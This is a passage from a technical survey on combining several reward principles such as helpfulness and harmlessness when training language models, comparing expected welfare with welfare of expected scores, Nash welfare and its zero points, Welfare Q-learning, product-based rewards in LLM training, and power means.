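The portfolio's guarantee covers only weighted sums. For the three responses about medicines, a portfolio of A and C contains an optimal choice for every pair of weights, but it omits B, which a developer might prefer.

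## Expected welfare and the welfare of expected scores

A developer who wants B as the answer needs a nonlinear rule, and then has to decide when to apply it. A policy usually picks its responses at random, so its scores vary from response to response. The developer can apply the rule to each response's scores and average the results, which gives expected welfare. Or they can average the scores first and apply the rule to the averages, which gives the welfare of expected scores. For a weighted sum the two are always equal, but for other rules they can lead to different choices.

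Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the scores, which for two scores is the square root of their product. The last row of the table shows a policy that gives A 31% of the time and C 69% of the time.

| Option | Expected scores | Expected Nash welfare | Nash welfare of expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| B | (5.5, 3) | **4.06** | 4.06 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| 31% A, 69% C | (5.55, 3.07) | 3.69 | **4.13** |

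In multi-objective reinforcement learning, expected welfare is called expected scalarised return (ESR), and the welfare of expected scores is called scalarised expected return (SER). *AETDICE* (2026) describes them as the two standard criteria for nonlinear rules. Welfare economists call expected welfare an ex post criterion, because it applies to outcomes after uncertainty is resolved, and they call the welfare of expected scores an ex ante criterion.

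### Jensen's inequality

The mixed policy has a lower number in the third column than in the fourth because Nash welfare is concave, meaning that its value at a mixture of two score lists is at least the corresponding mixture of its values at those lists. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare is at most the welfare of expected scores for any concave rule W.

1. Let m be the policy's expected scores. Because W is concave, some flat surface L touches it at m and lies on or above it everywhere else. So W(x) ≤ L(x) for every score list x, and W(m) = L(m).
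2. Average both sides over the policy's responses. L is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its average is its value at the average scores, which is L(m).
3. Therefore the average of W(x) is at most L(m), which equals W(m).

For the mixed policy, the flat surface is about 0.372 times helpfulness plus 0.672 times harmlessness. Its height is 4.02 at A, where Nash welfare is 3, and 4.18 at C, where Nash welfare is 4. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the two heights average to 4.13, which is the welfare of the expected scores.

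The plain product is not concave, so the inequality can fail for it. A policy that scores (10, 10) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise has an average product of 50, while the product of its average scores is 25. If a developer averages the scores first, the product and the geometric mean rank policies the same way. If they apply the rule to each answer before averaging, the two can rank policies differently, so the term "Nash welfare" doesn't fully specify the rule unless it says which one is used.

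### What each order gives up

Harsanyi's theorem implies that a nonlinear rule violates at least one of his premises. Expected Nash welfare satisfies the VNM axioms but, like the average product discussed earlier, violates ex ante Pareto. It ranks B above the mixed policy, by 4.06 to 3.69, although the mixed policy is better on both principles.

Nash welfare of expected scores ranks the mixed policy above B, as ex ante Pareto requires, and so does any rule that increases with each expected score. But Nash welfare of expected scores violates independence. It ranks C above A, so by independence a policy that gives A 31% of the time and C otherwise should rank below one that always gives C. Instead, the mixture has a value of 4.13, compared with 4 for always giving C.

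The same Nash measure ranks B above both A and C, so B would be better than whichever response the mixed policy gives. Yet the rule ranks the mixed policy above B. This violates statewise dominance, the condition that an option which is better however chance turns out is better overall. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists find this condition compelling and that many alternatives to expected utility theory satisfy it. A system that followed the rule would also have to avoid reconsidering its answer to a prompt after the draw, because applying the rule again to either A or C alone would replace it with B.

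### How long an episode lasts

In reinforcement learning, whether researchers average the rewards before or after applying the rule that combines them mostly depends on how people will use the policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a single-step example in which the rule multiplies the two rewards. One action gives rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and another always gives (1, 1). The first action's expected rewards are (1.5, 1.5), with a product of 2.25, compared with 1 for the second action. But the rewards the first action actually gives always have a product of 0. The survey recommends averaging first when the same user runs the policy many times and the rewards accumulate, and applying the rule first when each run serves a different person.

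Its medical example illustrates the second case. A drug policy could give one patient complete relief with terrible side effects, and the next patient no side effects and no relief. This looks excellent on average, but neither patient has a good outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed, early days make up for late ones and only the average journey time matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be judged separately.

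Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third order, which applies the rule at every step and then sums the results. They argue that one problem can call for all three. In their example, a work schedule can be safe each day but unsafe over a month. Three employees rotate through three tasks that expose them to a toxin. The most skilled worker, on the most toxic task, absorbs 17.5 units a day on average, which is below the region around 25 where the paper's measure of a single day's outcome falls steeply. After 30 days on the same task, though, the total is 525, well past the 400 or so at which the monthly measure falls.

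In Fan and colleagues' example of two users, one policy gives rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The random policy has a Nash welfare of expected rewards of 0.5, slightly higher than the other policy's. But its expected Nash welfare is 0, because in every episode one user gets nothing. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. It is easy to miss how much the example depends on what counts as an episode.

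In their example, each user loses almost nothing in expectation under the steady policy, but the loss could be much larger. The steady policy would still win if it gave each user only 0.01, even though the random policy gives each an even chance of 1. Their objection to the random policy also weakens if the same two users come back a thousand times, since each will get their way about half the time. Fan and colleagues accept that kind of unevenness within an episode. They describe a shopping assistant that buys one household member's favourite dessert and allows for this in later weeks. If each week were a separate episode, the assistant would have no reason to allow for earlier purchases.

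For a chatbot, the episode might be one response, one conversation or a year of use by the same person. Reinforcement learning that scores single responses with a nonlinear reward computes expected welfare with each response as an episode, whether or not the developer considered other options.

### Diamond's coin toss

The argument is older among economists, and there it concerns fairness. In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the premise that society's preferences should satisfy the VNM axioms, in a comment on Harsanyi's article that reused its title (Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*). Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, restate his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, here called Ann and Bob. It can give the good to Ann or toss a coin for it. If it is indifferent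 between giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob, the independence axiom implies that it is also indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob "a fair shake".

The objection also applies to rules other than Harsanyi's weighted sum. If getting the good has utility 1 and missing out has utility 0, expected Nash welfare is 0 whether or not the government tosses the coin. Mongin and Pivato point out that statewise dominance is enough to make the government indifferent, provided it treats the two citizens alike. So the objection counts against every symmetric rule that evaluates each outcome first and then averages. By contrast, the Nash welfare of expected utilities is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for giving the good to Ann.

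Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a government should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else, and Sen replied that the standards themselves were in dispute. Mongin and Pivato think another of his arguments has more merit. In that argument, Ann and Bob have already been through a "great lottery of life". Before it, neither knew which of them they would be, so each had an equal chance of being the one the government favours, and a further toss adds nothing. The argument works only if uncertainty about who one is obeys the same axioms as uncertainty about what will happen, and Grant and colleagues denied in 2010 that it does. Harsanyi also argued that giving moral value to artificial lotteries would lead to very strange policies. He thought that anyone who found the sum insufficiently egalitarian should give up his Pareto premise rather than expected utility.

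Another way to keep the sum is to describe the outcomes more fully. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, includes the fairness of the procedure in the social state. "Ann has the good after a fair toss" and "Ann has the good because an official picked her" are then different outcomes, and a sum of utilities can rank them differently. The drawback is that the utilities must then reflect how people feel about procedures as well as what they receive.

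The intuition about fairness can also favour the opposite approach. Mongin and Pivato take a case from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, in which the choice is between giving Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain and tossing a coin to give one of them 4 and the other 0. The toss equalises their expectations at 2 each but guarantees a wider gap between them. Nash welfare of expected utilities favours the toss, by 2 to 1.73, while expected Nash welfare favours the certain option, by 1.73 to 0. Adler and Sanchirico side with the certain option. Following their approach would typically mean spending more to prevent risks such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which expose everyone to a small chance of harm but end up ruining a few people.

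### Rules that build on one order or mix the two

Epstein and Segal accept Diamond's objection and look for axioms to replace independence for society's preferences. They assume that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people prefer one and some the other, then tossing a fair coin between them is strictly better than either. They also assume mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, then, for example, a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second is as good as the reverse. With a strong Pareto condition and continuity, these assumptions hold exactly when society's ranking can be represented by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each utility and favours mixtures.

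For two principles with positive scores, the product of expected scores is such a function, which gives Nash welfare of expected scores an axiomatic defence. This defence does not extend to three principles. Suppose two policies have expected scores of (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2), so that both products are 8. A mixture with one third of the second policy has a product of 10.7, and one with two thirds has a product of 11.1. Mixture symmetry requires these products to be equal, so it fails. It is hard to see why adding honesty to helpfulness and harmlessness should disqualify a rule that was acceptable before, although the axiom seems reasonable for two balanced claims.

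Mongin and Pivato describe a proposal by Fleurbaey (2010) that starts from statewise dominance and keeps ex ante Pareto only when there is no risk or when, in each outcome, everyone has the same utility. This leads to a form of expected welfare that averages, across outcomes, the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For Nash welfare, this level is the geometric mean. For example, the level for (9, 1) is 3, because (3, 3) has the same product.

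This settles the earlier question of whether to average products or geometric means. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and compare a steady policy that always scores (0.6, 0.6) with an erratic one that scores (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise. Both principles have a higher expected score under the steady policy, and they never conflict. The average geometric mean is also higher under the steady policy (0.6 against 0.5), but the average product is higher under the erratic one (0.5 against 0.36). If the scores are VNM utilities, a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5, therefore adds a preference for risk that neither score contains. Taking the square root before averaging would remove that preference, but not the conflict with ex ante Pareto over B. It would also not answer Diamond's objection, because the toss and the gift to Ann would still tie.

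One compromise is to take a weighted average of expected welfare and the welfare of expected scores. The mixed policy of A and C then scores higher than B once the welfare of expected scores has about 85% of the weight. Gajdos and Maurin (2004) axiomatised a more general rule of this kind. Fleurbaey objects that such averages can violate both statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto.

### Half harmful and half useless

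In the earlier example, a system's answers score (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) otherwise, so each answer is either dangerous or useless. Any rule that depends only on expected scores, including Nash welfare and even maximin of expected scores, must rank this system equal to one whose answers always score (5, 5). Such rules ignore how scores combine within an answer, even when they seem stricter than a weighted sum. Expected Nash welfare takes this into account, and is 0 for the first system and 5 for the second.

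Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that the choice between ex ante and ex post reasoning applies to competing standards of value as well as to people. They also allow standards that don't follow expected value, and then even a sum can depend on whether one combines the standards or the possible outcomes first. For example, if a developer judges a policy's harmlessness by its worst answer, the mixture of A and C scores 1 on harmlessness instead of 3.07. This lowers its equal-weight sum to 6.55, below B's 8.5, whereas summing the scores within each answer and then averaging gives 8.62, above B.

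Diamond's reason for averaging first doesn't carry over so easily. Bob has a claim to the good, and a fair chance goes some way towards meeting it, but harmlessness has no such claim. A user who receives a dangerous answer gains nothing if the next user's answer is perfectly safe.

The case for ex ante Pareto is also weaker here, because it normally rests on respect for what people want. Suppose every user's VNM utility for an answer is the geometric mean of its two scores, since an answer has to be both useful and safe to be worth much to them. Every user then prefers B to the mixed policy, by 4.06 to 3.69. A developer who insisted on ex ante Pareto for the principles would choose the mixed policy anyway, and it is difficult to see why unanimity among principles should take priority over the unanimous preference of users.

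But the system's answers also affect people other than its users. If someone misuses the list of amounts in A, the victim is probably somebody else, whose risk depends on how often the system gives such answers in total. Suppose that each additional point of harmlessness reduces expected injuries by the same amount, and that helpfulness measures hours saved. The mixed policy then causes fewer injuries than B and saves more time. A developer who chose B because its individual answers look more balanced would be accepting extra injuries.

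Whether to average the scores before or after applying the rule depends on what they measure. For quantities that add up across answers, such as injuries, averaging first is right, and a nonlinear rule needs a separate justification, such as damage that accelerates as the total grows. Most reward-model scores are closer to ratings of how good a single answer is. For those, applying the rule to each answer first seems the better default. A system half of whose answers are harmful and half useless then gets a low score, as it should.

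## Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the scores together, after measuring each one from a chosen zero point. For scores x₁ to xₙ and zero points d₁ to dₙ, the rule maximises

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ).

The logarithm of this product is ln(x₁ − d₁) + … + ln(xₙ − dₙ), which resource allocation researchers call proportional fairness. It ranks single responses in the same order as the product, but it is a sum in which each additional point adds less than the one before.

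With both zero points at 0, the rule compares responses by the ratios of their scores. Going from C to B raises helpfulness by 37.5%, from 4 to 5.5, and cuts harmlessness by 25%, from 4 to 3. Since 1.375 times 0.75 is about 1.03, B's product is about 3% higher.

### From bargaining to social welfare

The mathematician John Nash introduced the product in 1950 as a solution to a bargaining problem. Two parties can reach any of several agreements, or mix agreements at random. If they reach none, each gets a fallback utility, and the pair of fallback utilities is the disagreement point. Nash proposed four conditions on the agreement they should reach:

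1. No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
3. Changing the unit or zero point of one party's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
4. Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the agreement.

The only rule that meets all four conditions picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. The mixtures of A and C show why. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the mixture with the largest product has expected scores of (5.33, 3.2). By the third condition, we can change the units so that this mixture scores (1, 1). A then scores (1.69, 0.31) and C scores (0.75, 1.25), each adding up to 2, while B's scores add up to 1.97. The original problem therefore fits inside a larger one that contains every pair of gains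 adding up to 2 or less. The larger problem is symmetric, so the first two conditions select (1, 1). Removing the extra options restores the original problem, and by the fourth condition (1, 1) is still the solution.

Other derivations start from how negotiators behave. In one standard model, two parties take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. As they become more patient, their agreement approaches Nash's solution, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, derives the same solution from a single decision by each party, given three conditions on what each believes the other will do. These derivations give a reason to expect negotiated agreements to maximize the product. A developer who multiplies scores for helpfulness and harmlessness has to rely on the axioms instead,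 because no negotiation takes place.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the bargaining solution into a social welfare function. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", one of the worst states for every individual. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Nakamura and Kaneko's axioms to policies that serve several agents, each with its own expected total reward. The four axioms are a strict Pareto condition, anonymity, continuity, and a requirement that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratios between each agent's rewards under them. Mandal and Gan prove that any measure satisfying all four axioms ranks policies by the product of expected rewards.

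Suppose two responses have positive scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the products of their scores are equal, as with (8, 2) and (4, 4). The first response has twice the helpfulness and half the harmlessness of the second. The same ratios hold between (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally good by anonymity, so the ratio axiom implies that (8, 2) and (4, 4) are equally good. If the products differ, we can lower the scores of the response with the higher product until the products match. The lowered response is then as good as the other response, so the original is better by the Pareto condition.

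The case for Nash welfare therefore depends mostly on the ratio axiom, which is a strong assumption. A developer who accepts it has to treat a fall in harmlessness from 8 to 4 as just as bad as a fall from 2 to 1, given the same change in helpfulness. This might be reasonable if 0 means a catastrophe, but it is hard to defend if 0 is just the lowest number on a rating form.

### Choosing the zero point

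*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that designers must specify the disagreement point but usually leave it implicit. The choice matters a lot for the three responses about medicines. The table shows their products for four different zero points for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Zero point | What it could represent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | The bottom of both rating scales | 9 | **16.5** | 16 |
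| (0, 2) | A minimum standard for harmlessness | Excluded | 5.5 | **8** |
| (3.9, 0) | A starting model that is fairly helpful but unsafe | **5.1** | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| (0, −100) | The worst response on each principle | **909** | 566.5 | 416 |

Setting the zero point at a minimum standard for harmlessness rules out A and makes C better than B, because B only just meets the standard. Using the starting model as the zero point favours the most helpful response, because that model is already fairly helpful. In bargaining, a party with a good fallback can hold out for more, and the product likewise favours principles on which the starting model already does well. A developer who wants training to correct the starting model's weaknesses would probably want to favour the principles on which it does poorly.

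The last row is closest to Nakamura and Kaneko's choice of origin. If the worst possible response is far more dangerous than any of the three responses, their harmlessness scores are almost equal in percentage terms, so the product depends mostly on helpfulness.

A refusal works badly as a disagreement point for a chatbot, even though it seems a natural fallback. Refusing is usually at least as harmless as any answer, so the bargaining problem has no solution with positive gains for both principles. A refusal could work only where refusing does some harm, as it might when a parent asks for help because their child has swallowed something.

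Responses that fall below the zero point need separate treatment, because two negative gains have a positive product. With zero points of (6, 5), C's gains are −2 and −1, so their product is 2, even though C is worse than the fallback on both principles. Bargaining theory avoids this by considering only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

Developers can also compute the zero point instead of choosing it. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first treats the objectives as players in a competitive game and finds an equilibrium. The objectives' losses at this equilibrium become the disagreement levels, and a second phase maximises the product of the improvements over them. This avoids picking an arbitrary number, but there is no obvious moral reason to use the equilibrium as the baseline.

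### The veto at zero

If one score is at its zero point, the product is zero whatever the other scores are, so each principle has a veto. Small changes in scores just above zero also have a large effect on the product. Raising harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, as does raising helpfulness from 4 to 8.

Developers often want a zero for harmlessness to make the whole product zero, but a zero for helpfulness has the same effect. Under OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, a useless refusal with scores of 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would receive zero, the same as a fully helpful but dangerous answer. Yuan and colleagues largely avoid this tie by also counting indirect help, such as safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal, as helpfulness, so a good refusal scores above zero. Their safety score is 0 only for severe or definite violations, and borderline ones receive intermediate values.

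In a controlled comparison, outside reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. The new model also received a third fewer of the lowest safety ratings. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. The two models were also fine-tuned on different examples, so these gains may not come from the reward.

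Vetoes become riskier as the number of principles grows. Suppose a developer multiplies scores on 89 items, the number that Gaebler and colleagues used from Anthropic's constitution, and the judge wrongly gives each item a zero 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 59% of flawless responses would get a total score of zero. Such errors would barely change a weighted sum.

### Learning to maximise Nash welfare

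Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is hard even when the environment is small and fully predictable. They start from the problem of dividing indivisible items among users to maximise Nash welfare, which earlier work had shown to be APX-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within an arbitrarily small percentage of the best. In their version, an agent sees the items one at a time and gives each to one user, whose reward is the item's value to them. The agent's best policy produces the division with the highest Nash welfare, so finding it is at least as hard as the division problem.

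Suppose two users both value three items at 5, 4 and 3. Every division gives a total of 12, so the equal-weight sum is indifferent between them. The highest product of the two users' rewards is 35, from giving one user the 5 and the other user the rest. Finding this division means searching over ways to split the items, and each extra item doubles the number of ways. If only expected rewards matter, the agent can toss a coin for all three items and give each user an expected 6, for a product of 36. This is why the Nash welfare of expected rewards is much easier to maximise, and Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method for it exists.

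Even that method requires knowing how the environment works. Mandal and Gan measure how much welfare a learner loses while finding this out. For the product of expected rewards, they prove that the unavoidable loss can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Part of this growth comes from the size of the product itself. If each agent can earn up to 10, the product can reach 100 for two agents and 100,000 for five.

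Maximizing expected Nash welfare also requires memory. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of n users, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1, and then the agent must give 1 to all but one user. An agent that remembers who got the first reward can leave out that user, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent whose choice depends only on its current state has to guess, and its expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

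Welfare Q-learning, Fan and colleagues' algorithm, adds this memory to Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. In the new version, each entry is a list with one number per user. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, set every user's accumulated reward to zero.
2. For each available action, add its list of expected future rewards, suitably discounted, to the accumulated rewards. Take the action whose total has the highest Nash welfare, apart from occasional random actions to explore.
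3. Observe the rewards and the next state. In that state, find the action whose list has the highest Nash welfare on its own, and discount that list by one step.
4. Move the table entry for the action just taken part of the way towards the observed rewards plus the discounted list.
5. Add the observed rewards, discounted back to the start, to the accumulated rewards, and repeat from step 2 until the episode ends.

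Suppose two users have accumulated rewards of 8 and 1, and two actions have expected future rewards of (5, 1) and (1, 3). Without memory of past rewards, the agent takes the first action, since its product is 5 and the other's is 3. With memory, it compares the total rewards, (13, 2) and (9, 4), whose products are 26 and 36, and takes the second.

Fan and colleagues argue that the table always converges, but their proof seems to have a gap. It relies on an update bringing any two tables closer together, which can fail near a tie. Suppose one table has (4, 1) and (1, 4.001) for two actions, and another has (4.001, 1) and (1, 4). The tables differ by at most 0.001, but step 3 selects (1, 4.001) from the first and (4.001, 1) from the second, which differ by about 3. Even if the table does converge, they don't claim that the resulting policy is optimal.

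They tested Welfare Q-learning in two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each route has its own reward. They compared it with a weighted sum, using whichever weights gave the highest Nash welfare. No weights produced rewards on every route, because the taxi kept serving the nearest passengers. The weighted sum had the highest total reward and the lowest Nash welfare, while Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward.

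Another baseline learned the best policy for each route, switched between them every 227 steps, and achieved nearly as much Nash welfare as Welfare Q-learning. So in this environment, most of the weighted sum's disadvantage came from sticking with one policy. In the second environment, where an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random, switching worked less well because each policy ignored nearby resources of other types. The agent that maximized the weighted sum largely neglected one resource.

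The main measure was Nash welfare, which gave an advantage to an algorithm designed to maximise it. Fan and colleagues also added a small positive number to every reward before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and this slightly weakened the veto. Learning slowed as the number of rewards grew. The method also relies on a table of states, so it can't be applied directly to a language model.

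### Products in language-model training

A language model can be trained on a Nash-like rule without any of this machinery if the rule applies to each response separately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, add up transformed Bradley-Terry scores. For a response with score rᵢ on principle i, the reward is the sum over all principles of

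ln σ(rᵢ − refᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here refᵢ is the score of a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(rᵢ − refᵢ) is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference on principle i. Wang and colleagues treat this as the probability that the response is "good" on that principle. The reward is then the logarithm of the product of these probabilities.

Wang and colleagues derive the logarithm from the way training works. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. They want the model to favour responses in proportion to their chance of being good on every principle. If γ is 1, u must then be the logarithm of that chance.

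The product equals the chance that a response is good on every principle only if the judgements are independent. For a given prompt and response, whether an annotator finds the response helpful must not affect the probability that they find it harmless. Without independence, a response with a 50% chance of being good on each of two principles could have a chance of being good on both anywhere from 0 to 50%, while the product is always 25%.

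Wang and colleagues compare two responses that a sum of raw scores treats as equal:

| Probability of being good on each principle | Sum of raw scores | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

With γ = 1, training on the transformed reward multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8, while training on the raw sum leaves this ratio unchanged. Independence hardly matters here, because whatever the correlation, the first response has at least an 80% chance of being good on both principles and the second has at most a 45% chance.

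The raw sum is also the logarithm of a product, but of odds instead of probabilities. Odds have no upper limit, so an excellent score on one principle can make up for a poor score on another. The product of probabilities limits this compensation because no probability can exceed 1. The slope of ln σ(rᵢ − refᵢ) is one minus the probability, so each principle's implied weight is its chance of failure. For the second response, the weights are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain on the weaker principle counts 55 times as much as an equal gain on the stronger one.

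The reference therefore serves partly as a disagreement point, and Wang and colleagues also use it in place of weights. Raising the reference for helpfulness lowers the probability of being good on helpfulness, so helpfulness gets more weight. Unlike a true product of gains, the formula still works for responses below the reference. Far below it, the transformed score falls almost one for one with the raw score, so the rule behaves like an ordinary sum and no response is ruled out completely. A refusal can thus serve as the reference for harmlessness, and Wang and colleagues use one when they train on harmlessness alone. When they combine the two principles, they set the reference for harmlessness at the starting model's median score and the reference for helpfulness at the median or the 75th percentile.

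They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of raw scores. For the weighted sums, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which makes the baseline stronger than the equal-weight sum in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both principles. The transformed sum had more successes at every level of drift from the starting model. It also did better when they skipped reinforcement learning and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses, so easier training does not fully explain the advantage.

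The measure of success favours the transformed sum because it gives no credit for an outstanding score on one principle. Some of the gain is also unrelated to combining principles. When Wang and colleagues trained on one principle at a time, the transformation still helped, and the models relied less on habits overrated by reward models, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional.

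*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Both are weighted sums. Answer quality makes up half of U, and length and speed make up the rest. L combines quality and length with a score for reasoning in a required format, so the model's "welfare" is little more than the provider's goals for it.

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the reward is zero if either party's welfare is zero. But each factor is a sum, so a zero score for answer quality alone does not make the reward zero. If all component scores run from 0 to 1, a completely wrong answer that is short, quick and correctly formatted can have U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.55.

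They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on this reward and another on the equal-weight sum of U and L. Averaged over four datasets, the geometric mean of the two parties' welfare was about 7% higher for the model trained on the product. But that model also had a higher total of U and L on every dataset (1.03 against 0.92 in mathematics, for example), so the model trained on the sum did worse on the objective it was trained to maximize. This suggests a problem with training, or chance, and is little evidence about whether the sum ranks responses badly. Human raters also preferred the product-trained model to its starting points, with an average satisfaction of 4.15 out of 5 against 3.73 for the better of them, but they didn't rate the model trained on the sum.

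Nash's solution can also apply to training updates. Nash-MTL does this, and Lu and Jiang describe a version of it for GRPO. At each step, every reward has a gradient, which is the direction of change to the model that would increase that reward fastest. The method looks for the combined update with the largest product of estimated improvements in the rewards, with no update as the disagreement point. If the gradients are perpendicular, each one gets a weight inversely proportional to its length, so a reward can't dominate just because its gradient is large. This balances the rewards' progress during training, but doesn't guarantee that the final model has the highest product of scores.

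### Percentages and exponents

Under Nash welfare, equal percentage gains count equally, provided they are small and measured from the zero points. At A, where helpfulness is nine times harmlessness, one point of harmlessness is worth about nine points of helpfulness. At C, a point of either is worth the same.

A developer who thinks that one principle matters more can raise its score to a higher power. With exponents a and b that add up to 1, the rule maximises

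helpfulnessᵃ × harmlessnessᵇ,

or, in logarithms, a ln(helpfulness) + b ln(harmlessness). If b is twice a, a 1% gain in harmlessness makes up for a 2% loss in helpfulness. Among the three responses, A wins when the exponent on harmlessness is below about 0.31, B wins between 0.31 and 0.53, and C wins above that. A weighted sum of the same scores never selects B.

Exponents also have a different effect from weights when a fixed total is divided between principles. If a developer could divide ten points freely between helpfulness and harmlessness, maximizing Nash welfare with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 would split them 7 and 3. Maximizing a weighted sum with the same numbers would put all ten points into helpfulness.

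Unlike weights, exponents keep their meaning when a scale's unit changes, but they still depend on the scale's curvature. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of two parties dividing a pie. The first values a share x at x, and the second values the remainder at √(1 − x). The product of these values is highest when the first party gets two thirds. Exponents of 2/3 and 1/3 would give the same split if both parties valued their shares in proportion to size, because taking the square root of a score halves its exponent. A developer who replaces harmlessness scores with their square roots therefore halves the importance of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, perhaps unintentionally.

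If a developer splits harmlessness into two nearly identical scores and multiplies them by one other score, harmlessness gets two thirds of the total exponent. Adding components also weakens the protection for each one. Mandal and Gan prove that, with n agents, the policy with the highest product of expected rewards gives every agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the policy that maximises the lowest expected reward, and that no better guarantee is possible. The guarantee is half for two stakeholder groups and about 1% for 89 principles.

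## Power means, maximin and other egalitarian criteria

The equal-weight sum and Nash welfare belong to the same family of averages, the power means, which differ in how much priority they give to low scores. For positive scores x₁ to xₙ and weights a₁ to aₙ that add up to one, the power mean with parameter p is

(a₁x₁ᵖ + a₂x₂ᵖ + … + aₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the weighted sum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the power mean approaches the weighted geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table applies the formula to the three responses about medicines, with equal weights. Its last column shows how many points of helpfulness would offset each point of harmlessness lost, for small changes from A.

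| p | Name | A | B | C | Exchange rate at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | **5** | 4.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 4 | **4.16** | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 3 | **4.06** | 4 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 3.88 | **4** | 81 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 3 | **4** | No limit |

A wins when p is above about 0.58, C wins when p is below about −0.34, and B wins in between. At C, where the two scores are equal, the exchange rate is 1 for every finite p.

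Lowering p also makes the weights matter less. Suppose harmlessness has 99% of the weight and conciseness 1%, and a response scores 9 on harmlessness and 1 on conciseness. Its power mean is 8.9 at p = 1, 8.3 at p = −1 and only about 1.6 at p = −10. As p approaches −∞, the weights cease to have any effect, so a trivial principle can decide the result as easily as an important one.

### The axioms behind the family

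*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists four requirements from welfare economics that lead to the power means:

1. Raising one score without lowering any other is an improvement.
2. Swapping the components' labels doesn't change the ranking.
3. If a component has the same score in two options, that score doesn't affect which option is better.
4. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

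With at least three components and a continuity condition, the third requirement implies that we can rank options by a sum of functions, one for each component. The second requirement makes these functions the same, so the sum is g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ). The exchange rate between a component at x and another at y is then the slope of g at x divided by its slope at y. By the fourth requirement, this rate can depend only on the ratio of x to y, so the slope must be proportional to xᵖ⁻¹ for some p. We can therefore take g(x) to be xᵖ/p, or ln(x) when p is 0, and the sum ranks single responses exactly as the equal-weight power mean does.

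With two components, the third requirement adds nothing to the first, so other rules also qualify. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) states a stronger version of the fourth requirement, in which adding the same constant to every score must also leave the ranking unchanged. Nash welfare fails this version because its ranking depends on the zero points, as shown earlier. Among the power means, only the sum and the minimum satisfy it.

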